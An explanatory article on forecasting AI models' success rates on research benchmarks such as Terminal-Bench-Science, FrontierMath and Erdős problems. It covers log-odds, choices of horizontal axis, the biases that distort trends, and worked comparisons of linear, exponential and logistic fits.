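# Projecting AI research success rates across future model generations

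## What does it mean to project AI research success rates?

Projecting AI research success rates means estimating the share of research tasks that future AI models will complete, based on the shares that earlier models completed. "Research" here covers mathematics, machine learning and computational science, which a model can do at a computer. Forecasters make these projections because developers replace their models every few weeks or months, usually with better ones, and many plans have to outlast any one model.

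Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, is a collection of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own work, such as classifying Greenland lakes by how they drain, or proving an inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026, succeeded in 10.5% of its attempts, according to the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. The next four Anthropic models on the board reached 21.4%, 30%, 40% and, on 22 September, 63.3%, a sixfold rise in under four months.

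Predicting the next model's success rate from those five numbers requires the recent pattern to hold for one more step. Predicting the rate for the fifth model from now requires it to hold through several models that nobody has built yet, at success rates that no model has reached.

### The basic terms

A *success rate* is the share of attempted tasks that a model completes to a stated standard. A *task set*, or benchmark, is the fixed collection of tasks. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the 70 science tasks, gives each model three attempts at every task, 210 in all, so a rate of 63.3% means 133 successes. A *model generation* is one release in a developer's series of models. Generations differ in how far apart they are released and how much the model changes, which complicates projection.

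Each model attempts these tasks within a *scaffold*, the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, so each success rate measures a model and its scaffold together.

A task set reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In Vals AI's October 2026 results for *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an older set of coding tasks, the top four models all score between 85% and 88%. The same four models range from 22.4% to 68.1% on the science tasks, a gap that the coding scores don't show.

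To *interpolate* is to estimate a value inside the range of the data, and to *extrapolate* is to estimate one outside it. A straight line between Claude Fable 5 (9 June, 21.4%) and Claude Opus 5 (24 July, 30%) gives about 27% for a model released on 9 July, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released that day, scored 22.4%. Interpolation can therefore be wrong, but data on both sides limit the error. Extrapolation has data on only one side. Projecting the success rates of future models always means extrapolating in time, and usually also in the success rate itself, since forecasters want to know about rates higher than any so far.

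### Log-odds

Success rates are awkward to extrapolate because they cannot pass 100%. Forecasters often get round this by converting a rate *p* into its *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, successes divided by failures, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 20% there is one success for every four failures, so the odds are 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. The scale is symmetric around 50%, so the log-odds at 80% are +1.39. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.60. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 80% adds 1.39 to the log-odds, while going from 80% to 99% adds 3.21, despite covering fewer percentage points. That fits a common intuition about reliability, because a model that moves from 80% to 99% has cut its failures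 by a factor of twenty.

Here are the five Anthropic models again, with their log-odds:

| Model | Released (2026) | Days since the previous row | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – | 10.5% | −2.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 | 21.4% | −1.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 | 30.0% | −0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 | 40.0% | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 | 63.3% | +0.55 |

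A crude projection takes the average step from one model to the next and repeats it. In percentage points, the average step is 13.2, which puts the next model at 76.5% and the fifth from now at 129%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the average step is 0.67, which puts the next model at 77% and the fifth from now at 98%. (To turn log-odds *L* back into a rate, compute 1 / (1 + e^−L).) The two methods start from the same five numbers and agree to within a point for the next model, but they differ by about 31 points for the fifth. Using log-odds keeps the answer under 100%, but that is not evidence that 98% is right, and other types of curve would give other answers.

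### Choices that come before the arithmetic

A projected success rate depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions requested science tasks hard enough that the leading models would complete only 10–20% of them at release, so a low early score reflects the selection of tasks as well as the state of AI. The mix of subjects also affects the rate. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 76.5% of its attempts in the mathematical sciences and 54.4% in the life sciences, so a set with more mathematics would have produced a higher overall rate.

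A success rate also depends on the *standard of success*. Terminal-Bench uses tests written for each task to check the model's output, such as a proof, a simulation or a data file, and averages the results over attempts. A stricter or looser standard can change the rate substantially. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example from software engineering. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 (74%) at least some of the time and four (21%) reliably.

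Refusals raise a similar problem. For safety reasons, Fable 5 sometimes passed questions, most often science questions, to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one of which included Opus 4.8's answers.

The projected trend depends on *which models* are included. Four models from other developers came out in August 2026 and scored between 3.8% and 8.1% on the science tasks, below Opus 4.8's score in May. A line through every release therefore climbs more slowly than a line through the leaders. Many forecasters include only models that were the best so far on the day of release, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. This rule excludes Opus 5.5, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached 68.1% on 3 September. The rule suits a question about the most that AI can do, but it is a poor guide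 to what a typical or cheap model will do.

Finally, the forecaster has to fix *the budget per attempt* and the scaffold. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of each other on the science tasks, but the full run cost about $14,200 for Fable 5 and $4,200 for Sol. A spending cap could well have separated their scores. The scaffold and test set-up can also affect scores. Fable 5.1 has 40% on Snorkel AI's board, while *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a developer-reported 53% for the same model on the same benchmark. If a forecaster takes one model's score from the first source and its successor's from the second, the apparent progress, or lack of it, will partly reflect differences in how the models were tested.

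### What runs along the horizontal axis

The success rate goes on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows some measure of model progress, which could be generation number, release date, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) or a capability index.

Generation number is a poor measure of time, though it is the natural choice for a question about "the next model". According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by only two and a half months. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, more than fourteen months after Claude 3 Opus. Even in the table above, the gaps range from 12 to 45 days.

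The projection depends on whether progress is measured per model or per day. One average step from Opus 5.5 gives 77% for the next model, whether it arrives in two weeks or in three months. If log-odds instead grow steadily with time, at the average rate over those 117 days, a model that arrives after two weeks should score about 70%, and one that arrives after three months about 93%.

Version numbers don't settle what a generation is, either. Anthropic's step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, a minor revision by its name, nearly doubled the success rate. Some releases carry two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model with two levels of safeguards. The table also interleaves two product lines. If the forecaster counts only the Opus models, there are three generations instead of five, the average step doubles to 1.34, and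 the projection for the "next model" is 87% instead of 77%. Both counts imply the same daily rate of improvement, so the projections differ only because they define "generation" differently.

Using release date avoids most of this. Dates are public, they mean the same thing for every developer, and they give planners the answer in the form they want. But models improve because developers spend more on computing, find better methods and gather better data, not because time passes. Extrapolating a trend over time implicitly assumes that all of this continues at the old pace. Developers can also hold back a finished model for months, in which case the release date reflects a business decision.

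Training compute is closer to a cause of success, so a forecaster who uses it can ask what happens if spending slows. But developers often don't disclose it, and its relation to success changes over time because better methods let later models do more with the same amount.

A forecaster can also plot success rates against a *capability index*, a single score for each model estimated from its results on many task sets. The plot shows how a model's general ability translates into success on one particular set, but the forecaster must then also forecast the index. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps, predicting a model's rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. The rating is based on human judgements of head-to-head contests between models. Other forecasts change the vertical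 axis instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) converts success rates into a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Release date is the best default for most purposes, with generation number reserved for predicting how the next release will perform.

### Three claims that people run together

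"The next model will do better" is the most modest claim and the best supported. Five developers have models from more than one date on Snorkel AI's board, which gives eight steps from one date to the next. In all eight, the later model beat every earlier model from the same developer. The claim covers only the direction of change, not its size. It is also less reliable for small groups of tasks. In the mathematical sciences, Opus 5 scored 25.5%, against 33.3% for Fable 5 six weeks earlier, though with only 17 tasks that gap could be due to chance.

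A forecast that the success rate will reach X by date Y is a claim about speed, and it means little until the forecaster has named the task set, the scaffold and the standard for success. Pimpale and colleagues projected that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would succeed on 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and agents with little effort put into their scaffolds would succeed on 54%. Quoting only "87% by 2026" leaves out the scaffolding condition, which accounts for 33 points. A forecaster can also be right about the direction but wrong about the speed. In January 2026, Cotra forecast how far AI would get on software tasks by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her figures were much too low.

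"AI will do most research by date Y" is a claim about the world outside the task set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates what AI systems can do, what people actually deploy them to do, and how society changes as a result. These can be very far apart. In a survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The forecasts were made in 2023 and look old now, but both came from a single survey, and much of the 69-year gap must reflect what people think happens after the capability exists.

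Even a 100% success rate on Terminal-Bench-Science could not establish the claim about most research, because the benchmark's call for contributions rules out open-ended work such as generating hypotheses or reviewing literature. The share of research that AI does can also grow without any rise in success rates. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review in months. They conclude that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in fields like theirs, but that most research is not yet done this way. If they are right, checking and adoption limit AI's share of research in those fields, and a curve fitted to benchmark scores contains no information about either.

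### Who uses the projections

AI laboratories compare each new model with the trend when they decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, partly because the model's ability to speed up such research was "in line with current trends". The trend is an odd standard for this, since a model can become dangerous while staying on one that is steep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the scores go up with each model, and then Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. On biological risk, he asks what score would have counted as crossing it.

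Evaluators need to know how soon models will saturate their tests. Terminal-Bench sets the difficulty of each release against the strongest current models and retires tasks once models saturate them. If success rates climb as they did in the summer of 2026, a test set that takes a year to build has to be far too hard for the models available at the start if it is to be useful when finished.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and agree on signals for revising their plans. One such signal is that AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. This threshold applies to the broadest of the three claims, so an agency that watched only benchmark scores could miss it.

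Universities and funders take the longest to make changes. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a new curriculum or review policy designed around today's models will take effect only after those models have been replaced. A laboratory deciding on safeguards for its next release can work with a projection one release ahead, but a university that needs two or three years to change a degree programme has to look many releases ahead, where the simple methods above gave 98% and 129%.

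## How much have success rates on research tasks risen, and are the figures comparable?

Success rates on research tasks have risen a great deal in two years. Every test that Gusev and Bernal Neira found with results for both older and newer models shows a large gain. The table gives the scores they report, as of September 2026, with the change in log-odds added.

| Task set | Work tested | Earlier score | Later score | Change in log-odds |
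|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics problems | Under 2% (November 2024) | 98% (September 2026, different problems) | More than 7.8 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproducing published results | 21% (2024) | 78% (a model from late 2025) | 2.6 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 17% (October 2024) | 64% (February 2026) | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientists' own workflows | 10% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.8 |

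### Tests repeated on later models

The gains on CORE-Bench and MLE-bench are the easiest to interpret, because each is measured on a single benchmark. The maintainers of CORE-Bench declared it solved when the best score on its hardest tasks reached 78%, so they evidently did not expect 100%. The best score on MLE-bench rose by about 0.14 log-odds per month.

The leaders on Terminal-Bench-Science gained about 0.9 per month between the releases of Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and Astra in early September, more than six times the pace on MLE-bench. AI progress may have sped up, but the two benchmarks also contain different work. Terminal-Bench also asked for tasks that the leading models of the day mostly failed. A new model with different weaknesses will score higher on those tasks even if it is no better overall, so the first gains on such a benchmark can exaggerate progress.

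FrontierMath, a set of problems written by mathematicians, shows the largest rise and is the hardest to interpret. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. In September 2026 its maintainer, the research organisation Epoch AI, listed GPT-6 Astra at 98% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 88%. Those scores are for Tier 4 v2, the revised version of a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added later. Mathematical ability has clearly risen, since a model that solves nearly all of the harder problems would surely solve far more than 2% of the original ones, but the 2% and 98% scores come from different tests and so don't show how quickly it rose.

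In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, and human experts referee the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in the first batch, in February 2026. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three referees on each. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes them gathering at Harvard to grade.

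Seven of the ten problems in the second round received a passing grade. That 70% pools the results of four systems, counting a problem if any of them solved it. From the total alone, the best single system could have solved anywhere from two to seven problems. The two rounds also had different problems, systems and organizers, so their results do not form a trend.

Other research tests have only one data point. In early 2025 the best agent on a test of replicating machine-learning papers scored 27%, against 41% for a human baseline, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later result. On a 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, the best configurations finished 20. The evidence that success rates are rising comes only from tests that people chose to run again, and developers have little reason to publish a rerun on which their new model does badly. This probably makes the average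 trend look somewhat steeper than it is.

### Open problems and the missing denominator

Announcements of AI results on open problems, which are questions nobody has yet answered, often report only the successes, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of attempts. Open problems otherwise seem ideal for testing research ability, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist and every success adds something to the field.

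In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called "a selection" of results from an unreleased model. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that there was no word on how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The announced count rose tenfold, but a forecaster cannot turn either count into a success rate without knowing how many problems each model attempted.

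The best-documented success rates are for the problems of Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a public website. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had built by January 2026. The database showed a success rate of 1–2%, concentrated among the easier problems.

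Two larger runs gave similar figures, though both depend on what counts as a success. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a screening of 700 Erdős problems in which an AI system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Graders checked 200 of these and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful, and most were rediscoveries of known results. The success rate is 30% counting flagged solutions, 9% counting correct ones and about 2% counting meaningful ones. In the other run, an agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean, and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements come from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

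FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski built with Bloom for Epoch AI, was an attempt to measure the rate under controlled conditions. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be one whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model succeeds only by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours, without internet access or human help, though it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

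A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 (3%). The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Comparing Astra's 3% with the 1–2% from January hides most of the improvement, because the January successes were mostly on easier problems, while Bloom had chosen these 68 for their difficulty.

### One model, two rates

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its internal model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9.3%. This rate also depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.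 The success rate falls to about 6% if only full solutions count, and to about 4% if only the 42% of the 372 with a complete Lean proof count.

Leech and colleagues also point out that 9.3% is far below the 45% in OpenAI's earlier announcement. The 45% comes from a chart in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published four weeks before. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai read the same chart as showing a best rate of nearly 48% on a selected group of open problems, about three times Astra's best (*OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题*, 2026).

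Both rates appear to describe the same model, since OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, links to the September announcement for a description of the model. The fall from 45% to 9.3% is about 2.1 in log-odds, three times the average step between the Anthropic models on Terminal-Bench-Science, and it happened in a month without any loss of ability.

The choice of problems is the most likely reason. The September chart covered a selected group of problems, while the October release drew on about 4,000. The amount of computing may have differed too. OpenAI says the average October result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The highest rate on the September chart was the 48%, which suggests that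 OpenAI tried more than one setting.

Astra's results vary about as widely. Its rate on the September chart works out to 16%, a third of its successor's 48%, compared with 3% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős. A forecaster who took Astra's rate from Epoch AI and its successor's from the September chart would see a rise from 3% to 48%. Taking Astra's rate from the September chart and its successor's from the October release would instead show a fall from 16% to 9%.

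### Counting solved problems on a fixed list

Another approach is to count how many problems on an existing list get solved, regardless of how many attempts were made. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes this as a crude measure for mathematics, using lists such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. These lists are appealing because mathematicians drew them up without knowing what AI would be good at.

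*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people who relied heavily on them solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. One was the Riemann hypothesis, from Hilbert's list, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. This is strong evidence that the frontier of mathematics advanced quickly. But a count of solved problems isn't a success rate, because it combines the results of many models, people and budgets and leaves out how often each of them tried and failed. If laboratories aimed ten times as many agents at famous problems, the count would rise even if the models stayed the same.

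### Tao's list of shortcomings

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao made four general complaints about the evidence that AI can do research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise them.

Tao's first complaint is reporting bias, since people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. His second is that developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. It is also uncertain how much humans helped, because many of the people running these projects know a lot of mathematics and their prompts may have steered the model towards the answer. Finally, it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

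Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models are rarely tested on the same problems. Without such a comparison, nobody knows when models first became able to prove a given result. This is the most serious of the five gaps for projection. A forecaster could still estimate the slope from biased success rates if the bias stayed the same across generations, but not from a record that contains only the newest model's successes.

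A controlled benchmark addresses most of the issues listed by setting the problems, budget and scaffold in advance and publishing every result. Using open problems largely avoids overlap with earlier literature, although Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a new proof may still be a small variation on known methods.

### What bends the trend

Even careful measurements can make a trend look too steep or too flat if something other than the model changes between them.

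*A revised task set* can flatten or steepen the trend. Moving to harder problems, as FrontierMath did, lowers the later scores and flattens it, while removing faulty tasks raises them and steepens it. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, because its checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions. It also estimates that 10–40% of the problems in that collection have no solution of the required form. If so, a perfect model would score between 60% and 90%, and removing those problems would raise its score to 100%.

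*A larger budget* for later models steepens the trend. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run, Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200 instead of $300, and the same behaviour, it would have scored 0% like the other four models. Epoch AI also made many further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. These raised the number of resolved conjectures from two to five, and total spending from about $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000.

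Astra's prices were not yet public when Epoch AI ran the test, so it applied the spending limit using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra could therefore spend well over $500 on each problem. It disproved a third conjecture for $405 at Sol's prices, but Adamczewski and Bloom later removed that result from the score. Including it would have raised the reported success rate from 3% to 4.4%. Equal budgets also don't buy equal amounts of computing, since each dollar bought about half as many tokens from Astra as from Sol.

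*A better scaffold* also makes the trend steeper than the models' own improvement would, by an amount that varies a lot. Gusev and Bernal Neira compare two systems that both used Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both research papers that one system produced, while reviewers judged the papers from the other, Google's ScientistTwo, to be on a par with accepted conference papers. The tasks were different, and ScientistTwo's came with programs that scored each result automatically, so the scaffold may explain only part of the gap. In a more controlled comparison, researchers gave models the same kind of agent software and offline library that Epoch AI uses, and the models did no better than with a basic agent on a collection of open conjectures about integer sequences.

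The model and the scaffold often change together. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems on which GPT-6 Astra, given two hours per problem, produced no solution that passed the checks. OpenAI then tried the same problems with its internal models and its own scaffold and returned 21 proposed solutions, ten of which the benchmark's creators accepted as genuine. This is real progress for the whole system, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from the model, the scaffold or the computing time.

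*Developer-reported scores* probably make the trend look steeper on average, since a developer can choose a set-up that suits its model and its figures are often the first available for a new release. Of the four Terminal-Bench-Science scores that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, the benchmark team measured two (Opus 4.8 at 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 22%) and developers reported the other two (Fable 5.1 at 53% and Astra at 65%). The developer's figure is 13 points higher than the one on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Fable 5.1, but 3 points lower for Astra. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Astra is therefore 12 points by the developers' figures and 28 by Snorkel AI's.

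*Leaked answers* steepen the trend, because later models train on more recent text and so have had more chances to see a solution. This can affect even problems that everyone believes are open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom's website changed the status of 111 Erdős problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier. A model that found one of the old proofs in its training data would have appeared to solve an open problem.

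*Training aimed at the test* steepens the trend on that benchmark without an equal gain elsewhere. It is hard for outsiders to detect because developers seldom publish what they train on. OpenAI says it evaluates its models on open research problems during development. Even if a company doesn't train on such problems, it will tend to keep changes that raise a score it watches. In formal mathematics, a proof that passes the checker is valid however the developer trained the model, but success on Erdős problems could stop being a good guide to success on other mathematics. One warning sign would be a new model that improves much more on an old, public benchmark than on fresh problems from the same field.

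Removing solved problems from a list flattens the trend in success rates, because AI tends to solve the easiest problems first, leaving a harder list for the next model. Bloom observes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

Removing solved problems from a list can hide a large improvement between models. Suppose a list has 100 open problems, half of them easy and half hard. The first model solves 20 easy problems and no hard ones, so it scores 20%, and the organisers remove the solved problems. The second model can solve 30 of the original easy problems, including the same 20, plus 5 hard ones. It would score 35% on the original list, but on the 80 remaining problems it solves 10 easy and 5 hard ones, which is 19%. The published success rate falls from 20% to 19%, although the second model can solve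 nearly twice as many of the original problems.

These distortions do not reliably cancel out. Larger budgets, better scaffolds, leaks and targeted training raise the measured trend, and they are most likely on popular, public benchmarks. Shrinking problem lists and harder replacement problems lower it, mostly in tests on open problems. A forecaster who ignores both effects will tend to project too much progress on established benchmarks and too little on unsolved mathematics.

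### What a clean series would need

To compare success rates across model generations, researchers need to fix the list of tasks before any model attempts them and check that the tasks are sound. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows how much the checking matters. The study began with 100 supposedly open problems in geometric analysis. Eight turned out to be solved already, and several others had faulty or unclear statements, which left 87. The model resolved nine of them, or 10%. It had given every problem at least a 50% chance of success beforehand, so a model's own confidence can't replace a measured success rate.

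Comparing success rates across model generations also requires a consistent standard of success. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) covers 82 open questions in mathematics and theoretical physics, and Astra has the highest solve rate under every evaluator. But the evaluators are AI models that may share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many accepted solutions are wrong. If developers also replace the judging models every few months, the standard will change along with the systems being judged. Human referees are more trustworthy on novelty and significance, but they have to repeat the work for every new system, and First Proof needed thirty referees for ten problems.

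Grading proofs in Lean takes fewer resources and keeps the standard fixed, but it leaves out problems that are hard to state formally. It can also understate ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it. This can exaggerate a trend if later models improve faster at writing Lean than at mathematics. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) comes close to a workable design, with 200 mathematics problems in checked Lean statements, two independent checkers and three access conditions. Comparing results across the conditions helps a forecaster see whether a gain depends on what the model could consult.

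Older and newer models then have to attempt the same list with the same scaffold and budget, and the organisers have to publish every failure. When a solution becomes public, they should remove that problem for all models and recompute the earlier scores, as Adamczewski and Bloom propose for FrontierMath Erdős. This avoids the false decline in the example above, because both models face the same shortened list. The remaining problems will still be harder on average than the original list, so the recomputed series measures progress on hard problems only.

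Finally, the tasks have to vary enough in difficulty for several generations to score above 0% and below 100%. FrontierMath Erdős meets most of the other conditions but not yet this one. Four of its five models scored 0%, where log-odds are undefined, and the one remaining point is not enough to estimate a slope. Testing another model costs up to about $20,000, at $300 for each of 68 conjectures, which is little compared with the cost of developing one. Fitting a curve would require results from several later models, and by then the two conjectures that Astra resolved may have to be removed.

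## Which curve should be fitted to past success rates?

A logistic curve is usually the best choice for a success rate, because it stays between 0% and its ceiling. Choosing the ceiling is harder, because forecasters can seldom infer it from past scores and have to examine the tasks themselves.

### Four common curves

In the formulas below, *p* is the success rate and *t* is the generation number or release date. The forecaster chooses the constants *a* and *b* to fit the curve as closely as possible to the known success rates.

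A *straight line* adds the same number of percentage points with every generation:

p = a + bt

It assumes that going from 90% to 95% is no harder than going from 50% to 55%, and nothing stops it at 100%.

An *exponential* multiplies the success rate by the same factor with every generation:

p = a · e^(bt)

Assuming exponential growth makes sense for a quantity with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits an exponential to the time horizon, which can grow from minutes to months. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow exponentially only while it is low.

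A *logistic curve ending at 100%* multiplies the odds by the same factor with every generation:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds. The success rate climbs slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. When successes are rare, the odds and the success rate are almost equal, so the early part of the curve looks like an exponential.

A *logistic curve with a lower ceiling* levels off at some rate *L* below 100%:

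p = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Fitting a logistic curve with ceiling L means assuming that no model will ever solve a share 1 − L of the tasks, and that the odds of success on the remaining tasks grow by a constant factor.

### Three generations, four forecasts

Suppose three equally spaced generations score 20%, 35% and 50%. What will generations 4 and 8 score?

A straight line is the easiest curve to fit. Each generation adds 15 points, so generation 4 would reach 65% and generation 8 would reach 20 + 7 × 15 = 125%, which is impossible.

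The exponential fit is a straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of the scores, which are −1.609, −1.050 and −0.693. For three equally spaced points, the slope of the best-fitting line is half the difference between the last and the first, here 0.458. The line passes through their average, −1.117, at generation 2. It reaches −0.201 at generation 4, which gives a success rate of e^−0.201, or 82%. The exponential fails at generation 5, where it gives 129%, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

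The logistic curve works the same way with log-odds, which are −1.386, −0.619 and 0. The slope is 0.693 and the average is −0.668. Since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the odds double with every generation. The projected log-odds are −0.668 + 2 × 0.693 = 0.718 for generation 4, a success rate of 67%, and −0.668 + 6 × 0.693 = 3.490 for generation 8, a success rate of 97%.

With a ceiling of 60%, the forecaster divides each score by 0.6, which gives 33.3%, 58.3% and 83.3% of the ceiling. The log-odds of those figures are −0.693, 0.336 and 1.609. They average 0.418, and the line fitted to them has a slope of 1.151 per generation. Extending the line to generation 4 gives log-odds of 2.720, or 93.8% of the ceiling, which is a success rate of 0.938 × 60% = 56%. Generation 8 reaches 99.9% of the ceiling, a success rate that rounds to 60%.

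| Generation | Actual score | Straight line | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 35% | 35.0% | 32.7% | 33.9% | 36.2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| 4 | – | 65% | 82% | 67% | 56% |
| 5 | – | 80% | 129% | 80% | 59% |
| 8 | – | 125% | 511% | 97% | 60% |

The straight line fits the past success rates perfectly but gives an impossible forecast. The two logistic curves fit about equally well, with largest errors of 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points, but their final forecasts differ by 37 points. Over the past generations, they differ most at generation 2, by 2.3 points. In a run of 210 attempts, like those on Terminal-Bench-Science, that is a difference of about five successes, which could easily be due to chance.

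The next model's score would only partly settle which curve to fit. A score of 66% for generation 4 would be strong evidence against the 60% ceiling, but it would not distinguish the straight line from the ordinary logistic curve, which still agree at generation 5. Curves that agree on past models and nearly agree on the next one can differ widely a few models later, so accurate one-step forecasts are weak evidence that a curve's long-range forecast will be accurate.

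### How well real data choose between curves

Real benchmarks have the same problem. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S that levels off more gradually than it takes off) to the best scores to date on five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The tests consist of short questions, not research tasks. He estimated the ceilings of the two S-shaped curves from the data and compared the fits by AIC, which is lower when a curve is closer to the data and higher when it has more constants. A lower AIC is better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

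On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the three curves nearly tied, scoring 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the logistic and Gompertz curves scored almost the same, 16.7 and 16.8, and both did much better than the straight line. The straight line was clearly best on MATH, a set of competition problems, even though it can't hold beyond 100%.

The fitted ceilings are not reassuring either. They were 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval, a programming test. The arithmetic behind the impossible 104% is correct, but each benchmark supplied only seven to ten points for estimating the four constants of an S-shaped curve with a free ceiling. If the scores have not yet started to level off, almost any ceiling will fit them.

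For that reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* keeps to an exponential with two constants. With only 12 leading models in the data, its authors thought that a more flexible curve would probably fit the noise instead of the trend. They also considered a logistic curve for the time horizon, and concluded that without signs of levelling off it was essentially impossible to predict when a plateau would come, if ever. (Whether newer data show one is a separate dispute.)

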